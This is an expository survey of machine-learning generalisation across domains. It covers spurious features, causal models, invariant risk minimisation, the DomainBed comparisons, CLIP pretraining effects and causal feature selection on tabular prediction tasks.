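# Generalisation across domains in machine learning: causal structure, composition and external knowledge

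## What it means to generalise across domains, and why models might fail to

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. Generalisation across domains is a harder version, in which the model must keep working when the domain changes. A domain is a setting that produces data with its own statistics, such as one hospital, one style of picture or one type of robot. In the 2010s and early 2020s, many systems matched human experts on data like those their developers had collected, but lost much of their accuracy after changes that a person would hardly have noticed. Researchers have attributed this to three problems in particular: models miss causal structure, they cannot recombine what they have learned, and they lack outside knowledge or cannot use it.

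### Training data, test data and distribution shift

A model here is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at some y, such as the name of the animal in it. The developer collects n labelled examples and picks a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how wrong a guess is. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: look for the function with the lowest average loss on all the training examples pooled together,

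(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The developer ultimately wants a low loss on examples that nobody has collected yet. ERM is a sensible way to get it if old and new examples come from the same probability distribution P(X, Y), so that each pairing of photograph and label is as likely in use as it was in training. Developers usually ensure this in tests by shuffling all their data and setting a random part aside. Mathematical theory covers this in-distribution case well. For out-of-distribution data, which have different statistics, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, find that theory is limited and in general offers no guarantees. The difference between the two sets of statistics is called a distribution shift.

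Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect of a change in background using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to record wildlife. They took 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them, and tested it on pictures taken on other days by those ten and on pictures from nine new cameras. The new cameras were in the same region and recorded the same kinds of animals, but against different backgrounds. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures from the familiar cameras and 41.04% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate for new cameras was still more than twice as high.

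Performing the same task in a new domain is only one kind of generalisation. A model may also have to handle a new combination of parts that it learned separately, such as describing a cow on a beach after learning about cows and beaches separately. Or the task itself may be new. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between ice floes. A person who knows the game can switch more or less at once to getting the lowest possible score, or to only just beating a friend, whereas the game-playing networks of the time needed retraining.

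Published numbers often mix these demands. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report that an adapted version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scored 84.77% on African camera-trap images and 16.17% on American ones. Some of that fall must come from species missing from the training set, because the two continents have different animals. The loss can be milder where the species stay the same. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a classifier trained in the United States that reached 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species. It also cites one in Gabon that reached 90% at 227 unfamiliar stations, although some species there were missing from its training data.

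### Why low training error does not select the right rule

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a model must learn to tell cows from camels, using training pictures where nearly all the cows stand on pasture and nearly all the camels in desert. The model could classify the animals by their shape, or it could label green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels. If animal and landscape match perfectly, both rules have zero training loss, and the ERM formula gives no basis for choosing between them. Holding out a random tenth of the pictures for testing does not help, because the cows in that tenth are on grass too. Distinguishing the rules requires pictures that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach. Beery and colleagues tested a commercial recognition service on such photographs. It labelled a cow in an Alpine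 pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow by the sea its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, and not cow.

Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A person would want the model to use the animal's shape instead. When both features fit the training data, whatever leads a learner to favour one over the other is called its inductive bias.

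In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to distinguish stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules could separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position. The network used position, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved to other corners. Position was easy to learn because the network's layers connected every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network trained on the same images could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

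Every learner needs some such preference. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, infer this from the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which any learning algorithm that does better on some distributions does worse on others. The practical question is which preferences suit the world a model will encounter.

A lower score on animals in unusual places does not prove that a model relied on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP's mistakes on a benchmark of this kind and traced most of them to confusion between similar-looking classes. The background can therefore be a real shortcut but cause only a minority of the errors.

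### Observing and intervening

The difference between grass and shape is easier to state with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives for each variable how its direct causes and some random noise produce it. Arjovsky and colleagues offer one with three variables:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²

Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The sign := marks the direction of cause and effect. Changing X₁ changes Y, and changing Y changes X₂, but not the reverse. Loosely, X₁ stands for the animal's shape, Y for the label, and X₂ for the greenness of the picture, which depends on the animal because farmers keep cows on grass.

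If we pool equal amounts of data from two training domains, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, the linear predictor of Y with the lowest squared error is (1/16)X₁ + (15/16)X₂. It puts nearly all the weight on the spurious feature, X₂, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. By the standard of ERM this is correct, since the predictor has an average squared error of about 0.94, compared with 15 for predicting Y from X₁ alone.

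Suppose we now intervene by setting X₂ to one million, regardless of Y. Y does not change, because X₂ does not appear in the equation for Y, but the ERM predictor's output jumps to more than 900,000. The predictor that uses only X₁ is exactly as accurate as before. Before the intervention, however, it was much less accurate than the ERM predictor. The causal approach can have this drawback because a model that ignores unstable cues gives up accuracy wherever those cues hold.

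Everyday examples also show the difference between observation and intervention. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. In symbols, P(rain | umbrellas closed) differs from P(rain | do(umbrellas closed)), where "do" marks an imposed value. A model that has learned only P(X, Y) can predict one variable from an observed value of the other, but predicting the effect of imposing a value requires the structural equations, or at least the direction of the arrows in the causal graph.

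### Three explanations

Schölkopf and colleagues explain why models fail to generalise using the example of altitude A and average temperature T at weather stations. The joint distribution for Austria can be correctly written as P(A)P(T | A), which follows the causal direction, or as P(T)P(A | T), which goes against it. Switzerland has a different distribution of altitudes P(A), but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A) stays nearly the same and a learner using the causal form only has to correct P(A). In the other form, both factors change. They propose the general hypothesis that small distribution shifts change only a few causal mechanisms. Goyal and Bengio likewise propose that learners treat a change in distribution as the result of an intervention somewhere in the system. They contrast E = mc², which they expect to hold everywhere, with an equation for an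 economy that grows 5% a year, which holds until something happens to the economy.

The weak point is how a machine would get the causal model. Stork numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that, without further assumptions, observational data on the two variables cannot distinguish these explanations. A learner needs data from several environments, or experiments, or assumptions that somebody supplies. With photographs, it must first identify the variables, since pixels are not labelled "cow" and "grass".

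Another diagnosis is that models fail at composition. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a list of ten limits of neural networks by the psychologist Gary Marcus, makes this case and takes up an older argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Marcus's simplest evidence is a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever binary number he gave them, using only even numbers. The networks correctly copied the even numbers they had trained on and some new even numbers, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output digit was always 0 in training, and nothing in the data showed that it should copy the last input digit. The network had learned a separate rule for each digit, where a person sees one rule for all of them, and its rule for the last digit was "always 0". Lake and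 colleagues also count compositionality among their missing ingredients, along with causal models and learning-to-learn, which is the use of earlier tasks to master a new one faster.

The best-known figures on outside knowledge again come from Frostbite. The network that Lake and colleagues discuss trained on about 924 hours of play, while a professional gamer practised for about two, yet the network scored less than a tenth as much. Improved versions reached 96% of the human's score, still after a great deal of play. One reviewer objected that the contest was unfair because the human arrives with years of experience of objects, dangers and games. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. Marcus similarly complained that researchers trained networks to predict falling towers of blocks without giving them any of Newton's laws. This complaint is now the most dated, because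 language models trained on much of the internet routinely answer questions on which Marcus doubted deep learning had much to offer, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

The explanations overlap, and more than one can often account for the same failure. The researchers who propose them all believe that bigger networks and more data will not be enough. Goyal and Bengio, for example, call scale "important but insufficient".

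### Sutton's objection, and a fair test

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of the field against building human knowledge into AI systems. Chess researchers spent years encoding what people know about chess, but in 1997 massive search beat the world champion. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Each time, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while general methods kept improving as computation got cheaper. He concludes that developers should build in only search and learning, the methods that let a machine make its own discoveries.

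The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, which is built-in structure. Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and accept that their advantage may shrink as datasets grow. They still disagree about what more data can fix. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a program can generate as many positions as needed. But after adding a million more photographs of cows on pasture, grass would still predict cows just as well, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts. A larger dataset helps when it includes cows in other settings, such as beaches, and whether it does so has to be measured in each case.

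An added causal constraint, memory or program improves generalisation across domains if the system that has it beats a baseline with equal data, size and computation, on data that nobody used to tune either one. If researchers tune their own method thoroughly and leave the baseline at its default settings, the gap between the two partly reflects the difference in tuning. If they choose settings by looking at results on the test domain, that domain is no longer new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers on the subject did not report how they had chosen their settings. When they gave plain ERM a modern network and careful tuning, it averaged 85.7% on a collection of images in four styles, against 84.5% for the best specialised method in the earlier literature. Their network was also larger than those in most earlier papers, which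 is another reason to compare systems of equal size. In a talk summarised in AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021), Bengio urged researchers to stop relying on shuffled data and to design test sets around the changes that a system will probably meet in use.

Much of this argument predates the abilities that models have in December 2026. AIhub reported that in November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the aid of an AI model. No training set contains the solution to an open problem, so it is now hard to defend a blanket claim that neural networks never get beyond their examples. Yet *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), an October study of British wildlife cameras, lists new locations as a persistent difficulty, for the reason Beery and colleagues gave in 2018: a fixed camera keeps photographing the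 same background, and models rely on it. The open question now is which failures remain in systems this capable, and why.

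## Training image classifiers to ignore unstable cues: invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 as a training method to make a model rely on causal features without anyone having to list them. It requires training data from at least two domains, with each example labelled by domain. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass differs between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. The usual practice of shuffling all the pictures together would discard this information.

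Invariant causal prediction, an earlier statistical method, looks for variables that have the same relation to the answer in every domain. It searches through subsets of a given list of variables, but a photograph has only pixels and no such list, so IRM has to learn the features and check their stability at the same time.

### One classifier for every training domain

Think of the model as two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a guess. IRM is a search for a Φ on top of which the same w is the best possible classifier in every training domain. If Rᵉ is the average loss in domain e, the aim is to minimise

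Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower loss in any single domain.

In the three-variable model from the previous section, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, only the representation that drops X₂ meets this condition. The training domains had noise variances of 10 and 20. If Φ keeps only X₁, the best linear predictor of Y has a coefficient of 1 in both domains. If Φ keeps only X₂, the best coefficient is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. If Φ keeps both, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are (1/11, 10/11) in the first domain and (1/21, 20/21) in the second.

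Checking the condition directly is expensive, because each candidate Φ requires a fresh search for the best classifier in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called IRMv1. They let Φ output the prediction itself and reduce the classifier to multiplication by a number w, which they fix at 1. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · |∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)|² ], with the gradient ∇w taken at w = 1.

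The first term is the ordinary loss, as in ERM. The gradient in the second term is the rate at which the loss in domain e changes when all the model's outputs are scaled up slightly. When it is zero, no rescaling would help in that domain, so 1 is already the best "classifier" there. Squaring the gradient stops a positive value in one domain from cancelling a negative value in another. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

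In the three-variable model, the ERM predictor was (1/16)X₁ + (15/16)X₂. With half the squared error as the loss, its gradient is about +0.29 in the first domain, where its outputs are slightly too large, and −0.29 in the second, where they are slightly too small. ERM produces this predictor because the two gradients cancel in the pooled data, but the IRM penalty adds their squares. The predictor that uses X₁ alone has a gradient of zero in both domains.

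### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard set of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random in a quarter of cases, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

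*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes it easy to see why ERM goes wrong. When the two bits point to different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time in the pooled training data. Always following colour therefore produces the fewest training errors, with 85% accuracy in training but only 10% in the test domain.

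The real networks behaved much like this. With ERM, accuracy was 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, far below the 50% that guessing would give. With IRM, it was 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained with ERM on greyscale copies, which could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRM achieved most of the improvement in test accuracy that came from removing colour by hand.

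The comparison was uneven, though. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose worst accuracy across the domains, including the test domain, was highest, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings for both. IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall. But picking the IRM network that looked best on the training domains would have given a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

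### How many training domains IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, stability across the training domains extends to new domains if there are more than about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains. Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. With 100 input dimensions and 10 features, that means about 100 domains. They called this result pessimistic because two domains had been enough in their experiments.

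Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training domains linear IRM needs in a simple model of classification. Each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and dₑ unstable ones, whose averages differ between domains. Even with unlimited data from each domain, linear IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more than dₑ training domains. With dₑ or fewer, some combination of the unstable features always has the same best classifier in every training domain. Finding it means solving one equation per domain with dₑ unknowns, which is possible because there are no more equations than unknowns. The combination satisfies IRM's condition and adds information about the label, so a predictor that uses it has a lower training loss than the correct one, and IRM selects it.

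Colored MNIST meets this threshold, with two training domains and one unstable feature. A photograph of an animal has many unstable features, including vegetation, light, season and camera angle, but few datasets have more than a handful of domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a worse result for neural networks, which are nonlinear. They construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like the ERM predictor everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is exponentially small in the number of unstable features, so it looks like an excellent solution. Yet it is wrong almost every time in a test domain where the unstable correlations are reversed. They prove only that such a predictor exists; a given training run need not produce one, but nothing in the objective would discourage it.

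Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault, this one in the shortcut. In their example, shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and only 10% of the time in the test domain. The test loss is 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRM with a fixed multiplier. The fixed-multiplier version selects a predictor that relies on colour even more than the ERM predictor does. It is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and these two errors cancel out in a check that only measures the effect of scaling all outputs together. Adding training domains does not help as long as colour is right more than 72% of the time in each. All three predictors in this example give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks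 on the matching version of Colored MNIST, IRM did about as well as ERM.

Random variation in the data can also prevent any useful predictor from meeting the condition exactly. This happens if, for example, the shape cue is wrong in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the examples in three domains, instead of exactly 25% in each, and the colour rates are off by similar amounts. Enforcing the condition strictly then yields a model that always outputs zero.

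### DomainBed

These results leave open how well IRM works on ordinary pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose well-tuned ERM had beaten the published results of specialised methods, built a test suite called DomainBed to tune those methods equally well. It has seven datasets: Colored MNIST, rotated digits, the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, photographs from four older collections, and three sets that mix photographs with drawings and other styles. For each dataset, they held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings per test domain for each of nine methods, including ERM and IRM. With three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

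They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and keeps the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third uses images from the test domain, which a developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it as a reference point and do not regard it as a valid way to rank methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

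| Basis for choosing settings | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the rules. IRM had a higher average than ERM only when the settings were chosen using the test domain, and its 0.3-point lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% under the same rule, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

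An improved ERM baseline partly explains this result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, tuned it carefully, and randomly cropped the training pictures, shifted their colours or turned them grey. They describe such alterations as a way of removing features, so ERM already had some of the benefit that specialised methods are meant to provide. They add that some of those methods might still outperform ERM if researchers put similar effort into them.

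The choice of settings also matters. On Colored MNIST, with the reversed domain hidden, a network that relies on colour scores about 85% on held-out images from the training domains, while one that ignores colour scores at most 75%. A developer who selects networks by their accuracy on those images will therefore reject the ones that IRM is meant to produce. Choosing λ well requires some idea of how the new domain will differ from the old ones, which nobody knows. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete.

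### Whether these datasets could have shown a benefit

Defenders of causal methods can reply that most of DomainBed is the wrong test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes with the domain. In the other six, the pictures look different from one domain to another, but that relation stays the same. *OoD-Bench* (2022) separates two kinds of distribution shift in common datasets and reports that methods that are strong on one kind have limitations on the other.

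The wider evidence for this reply starts with *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found across many models that those more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate out-of-distribution. This pattern held for variants of two standard image collections, satellite pictures and wildlife cameras, and across network designs, settings and amounts of training data. The link was weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue images and some artificially corrupted pictures. If spurious features did serious harm in these tests, the models that exploited them best would score highest in-distribution and lowest out-of-distribution, and the correlation would be negative. The positive correlation means that ordinary improvements to ERM raise accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. New domains can still be hard, because every model can lose twenty points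 without changing the ranking.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that the datasets lack the right kind of shift, rather than that harmful spurious features are rare. They show in theory that a dataset reliably tests for causal features if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test domain, or become much weaker relative to the noise. Such datasets do not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found that correlation in most of the leading datasets they examined. They recommend using the few without it, and suggest building new datasets around external events that change real-world statistics, such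 as a pandemic.

Averages can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary test sets for groups of similar examples on which better in-distribution accuracy goes with worse out-of-distribution accuracy. They found such groups in widely used datasets, and some covered more than half of the test set. Because the search selects examples for this property, the size of the groups probably overstates the problem. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that spurious features are harmless. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features is enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

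I expect the reply to persuade people that DomainBed could have missed a benefit, but it is not evidence that the benefit exists. Colored MNIST has the right kind of shift, yet even there IRM had a clear lead in DomainBed only when test images were used to choose settings. Datasets designed around spurious features do not produce a clear winner either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one such dataset often do poorly on another, and they advise developers to rely on whichever dataset most resembles their own problem.

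### What web-scale pretraining changed

Meanwhile, scores on the older datasets rose because researchers started from networks pretrained on far more pictures. On the camera-trap pictures, where ERM had reached 47.2% in DomainBed, the leaderboard in HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists results between about 61% and 70%. These systems combine larger pretrained networks with added methods, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. The methods may still matter, since adding a further technique raised one system's score on a given network from 60.7% to 65%.

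Pretraining also makes it harder to know what counts as a new domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data, and recommends using weights pretrained without labels and testing each model on several domains. The leak could be large for CLIP, which matches images with captions, because its training images come from all over the web.

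Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much CLIP's performance on drawings, paintings and other renditions depends on having renditions in its training data. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from that data and found that CLIP still did well, but about 11 million other renditions remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and used them to extract 57 million photographs from a set of 200 million web images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the photographs alone and compared it with CLIP trained on 57 million images drawn at random from the same source.

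On test sets cleaned in the same way, the photographs-only model scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions. The model with the random mixture scored 37.0% and 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the first model's score on renditions to 40.8% and lowered its score on photographs by less than one point. So most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings came from training on drawings.

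Some of what the models learned from photographs did transfer, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. For a developer whose users send in drawings, wider training data is a good solution, whether or not the result counts as domain generalisation. The distinction matters for domains that the web does not cover, such as a new medical scanner. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain generalisation remains unsolved even with very large datasets. They expect the loss to persist at larger scales because it stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, but current models train on many more images than the experiment tested.

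Wider data can also target spurious features directly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models that accept both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples with many different misleading cues, then testing them on kinds of cue absent from that data. As the share of examples with misleading cues in the fine-tuning data grew, both models improved on the new cues and got worse on ordinary images, as the three-variable model predicts.

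Recent results for IRM itself are modest. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares IRM with ERM on a variant of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0% out-of-distribution and ERM 69.0%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0% and 90.0%. The paper attributes the contrast with DomainBed to colour being a simple cue that changes sharply between domains, while the changes in real photographs are subtle and spread over many features.

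Larger gains are possible when a developer has some data from the new domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that uses a small number of unlabelled test-domain images. It improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against misleading backgrounds, but by only 6.6% on a version of Colored MNIST, and some rival methods did worse than ERM. IRM uses no test-domain images, so it depends entirely on differences among the training domains. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) found that IRM works better the more widely the colour cue varies between those domains. For a test on text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) creates this variation deliberately by building training sets in which the spurious cues have different strengths. A developer using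 real photographs depends on the variation already present in them.

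## Using causal knowledge to predict from tables

IRM has to find stable features in raw pixels, but the columns of a table already have names, such as age, education or blood pressure, so someone who knows the subject can pick out the causes by hand. According to causal theory, a model for such data should predict the target from its direct causes and ignore the other columns.

### Why direct causes give the best worst case

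Suppose that the target Y is a weighted sum of the other variables Z plus independent noise,

Y := θ·Z + ε,

where the weight in θ is zero for every variable that is not a direct cause of Y. Somebody now sets the variables Z to values a of their choosing. The equation for Y still holds, so a linear predictor with weights β has an expected squared error of

((θ − β)·a)² + Var(ε).

If β = θ, the first term is zero for every a and only the noise remains. For any other β, some choice of a makes the error as large as one likes. The predictor that uses all the direct causes, with their true weights, therefore has the lowest worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give a more general form of this result, which they take from work by Nicolai Meinshausen:

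θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(Z))].

Here Q ranges over every distribution that interventions on Z can produce. The causal θ has the smallest worst-case average loss over these distributions.

The result needs strong assumptions. The table must contain every direct cause of Y, and no hidden variable may affect both Y and the columns. The new domain may differ from the old one only through interventions on the columns, so the mechanism that produces Y must stay the same. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, and under a mild shift another predictor can do much better. In the three-variable model from the earlier sections, the ERM predictor loses accuracy if X₂ becomes a noisier signal of Y in a new domain. But with σ² = 15, the variance of that noise has to rise from 1 to 17 before the causal predictor is as accurate as the ERM predictor.

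### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the advice on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a collection of tables whose test rows come from a different domain than the training rows, such as another region or income group. TableShift's creators had already compared 19 kinds of model on it. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in this comparison, methods designed for distribution shift did not consistently beat gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

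Nastl and Hardt first sorted the columns of each table by their causal relation to the target, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, the model predicts who has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. They labelled four of the 25 features causal: education, sex, marital status and former smoking. These almost certainly affect the risk of diabetes, and it is hard to argue that diabetes affects them. The 17 "arguably causal" features include those four and others, such as obesity, diet and exercise, that may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. For example, lack of exercise raises the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to exercise. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them and not the reverse.

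For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed for distribution shift, and causal methods such as IRM. They tuned each method over 50 trials using data from the training domains only. They then measured the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domains, so a gap of −0.05 means that accuracy was five percentage points lower in the new domain.

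In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy both in-domain and out-of-domain, within the margin of error. The models with arguably causal features came second, and those with only strictly causal features came last. The shift gap was significantly smaller for the models with all features in seven tasks, and the strictly causal features had the smaller gap only in predicting hospital deaths. There the causal models mostly predicted the majority answer for everyone, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The same thing happened in seven of the 16 tasks, because the strict lists were often very short. For hospital deaths, the list had five features out of 7,491. The arguably causal features give a fairer comparison, and their shift gap was indistinguishable from that of all features in 15 tasks. Restricting the models to these features did little harm, but it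 did not make them more stable across domains.

Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Models trained on these features alone did no better in-domain than a model that always gives the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

Algorithms that choose or weight the features themselves did not support the theory either. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and four related methods, but these methods did not improve on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in any of them. Nastl and Hardt also tried causal discovery, which infers the arrows of a causal graph from data. Invariant causal prediction, the forerunner of IRM, returned a direct cause in only one of the six tasks where they could apply it. The PC algorithm, which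 tests which variables become independent once others are known, returned causes in four of 14. For unemployment, these included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

Since some labels were probably wrong, Nastl and Hardt also removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets of the features per task. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding, although that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

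Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but dispute that its assumptions hold in tables like these. They point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. They also give a reason why using all the features might work. If two domains differ only in how often each kind of person appears, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other, and a well-trained model with all the features comes close to it.

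### Unstable causes and stable correlations

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the experiment did not test the theory. They looked at the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage and checked how much the relation between each feature and the target changed from one domain to the other. Many features on the causal lists were among the least stable, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance. Many features on neither list had nearly the same relation to the target in both domains. A true causal mechanism should not change between domains, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables were distorting the relations.

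They illustrate the point with simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s·br + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. Take a single r, let a = b = 1, and give x, r and the noise a variance of 1 each, all independent. A predictor that uses only x leaves r and the noise unexplained, so its mean squared error is 2 whether s is 1 or −1. A predictor trained on both features learns x + r. As long as s stays at 1, only the noise is left and the error is 1. If s flips to −1, the prediction is off by 2r as well, and the error is 4 + 1 = 5.

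For values in between, the errors are 1 + s² for the causal predictor and 1 + (1 − s)² for the other, so the causal predictor wins once s falls below one half. In other words, the extra feature has to lose more than half its influence before it does any harm. According to Machlanski and colleagues, the non-causal features in the three tasks had shifted little or not at all. (Read strictly as a structural equation, the formula would make r a cause of y too, with an effect that changes between domains. It works better as a description of a correlation.)

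The reply explains the result convincingly but does not justify the original advice. Machlanski and colleagues fault the study for not checking whether features were stable before listing them as causal. A developer with data from a single domain cannot make that check, and causal knowledge was appealing because it would make the check unnecessary. Machlanski and colleagues accept that causality cannot be reduced to a rule for selecting features.

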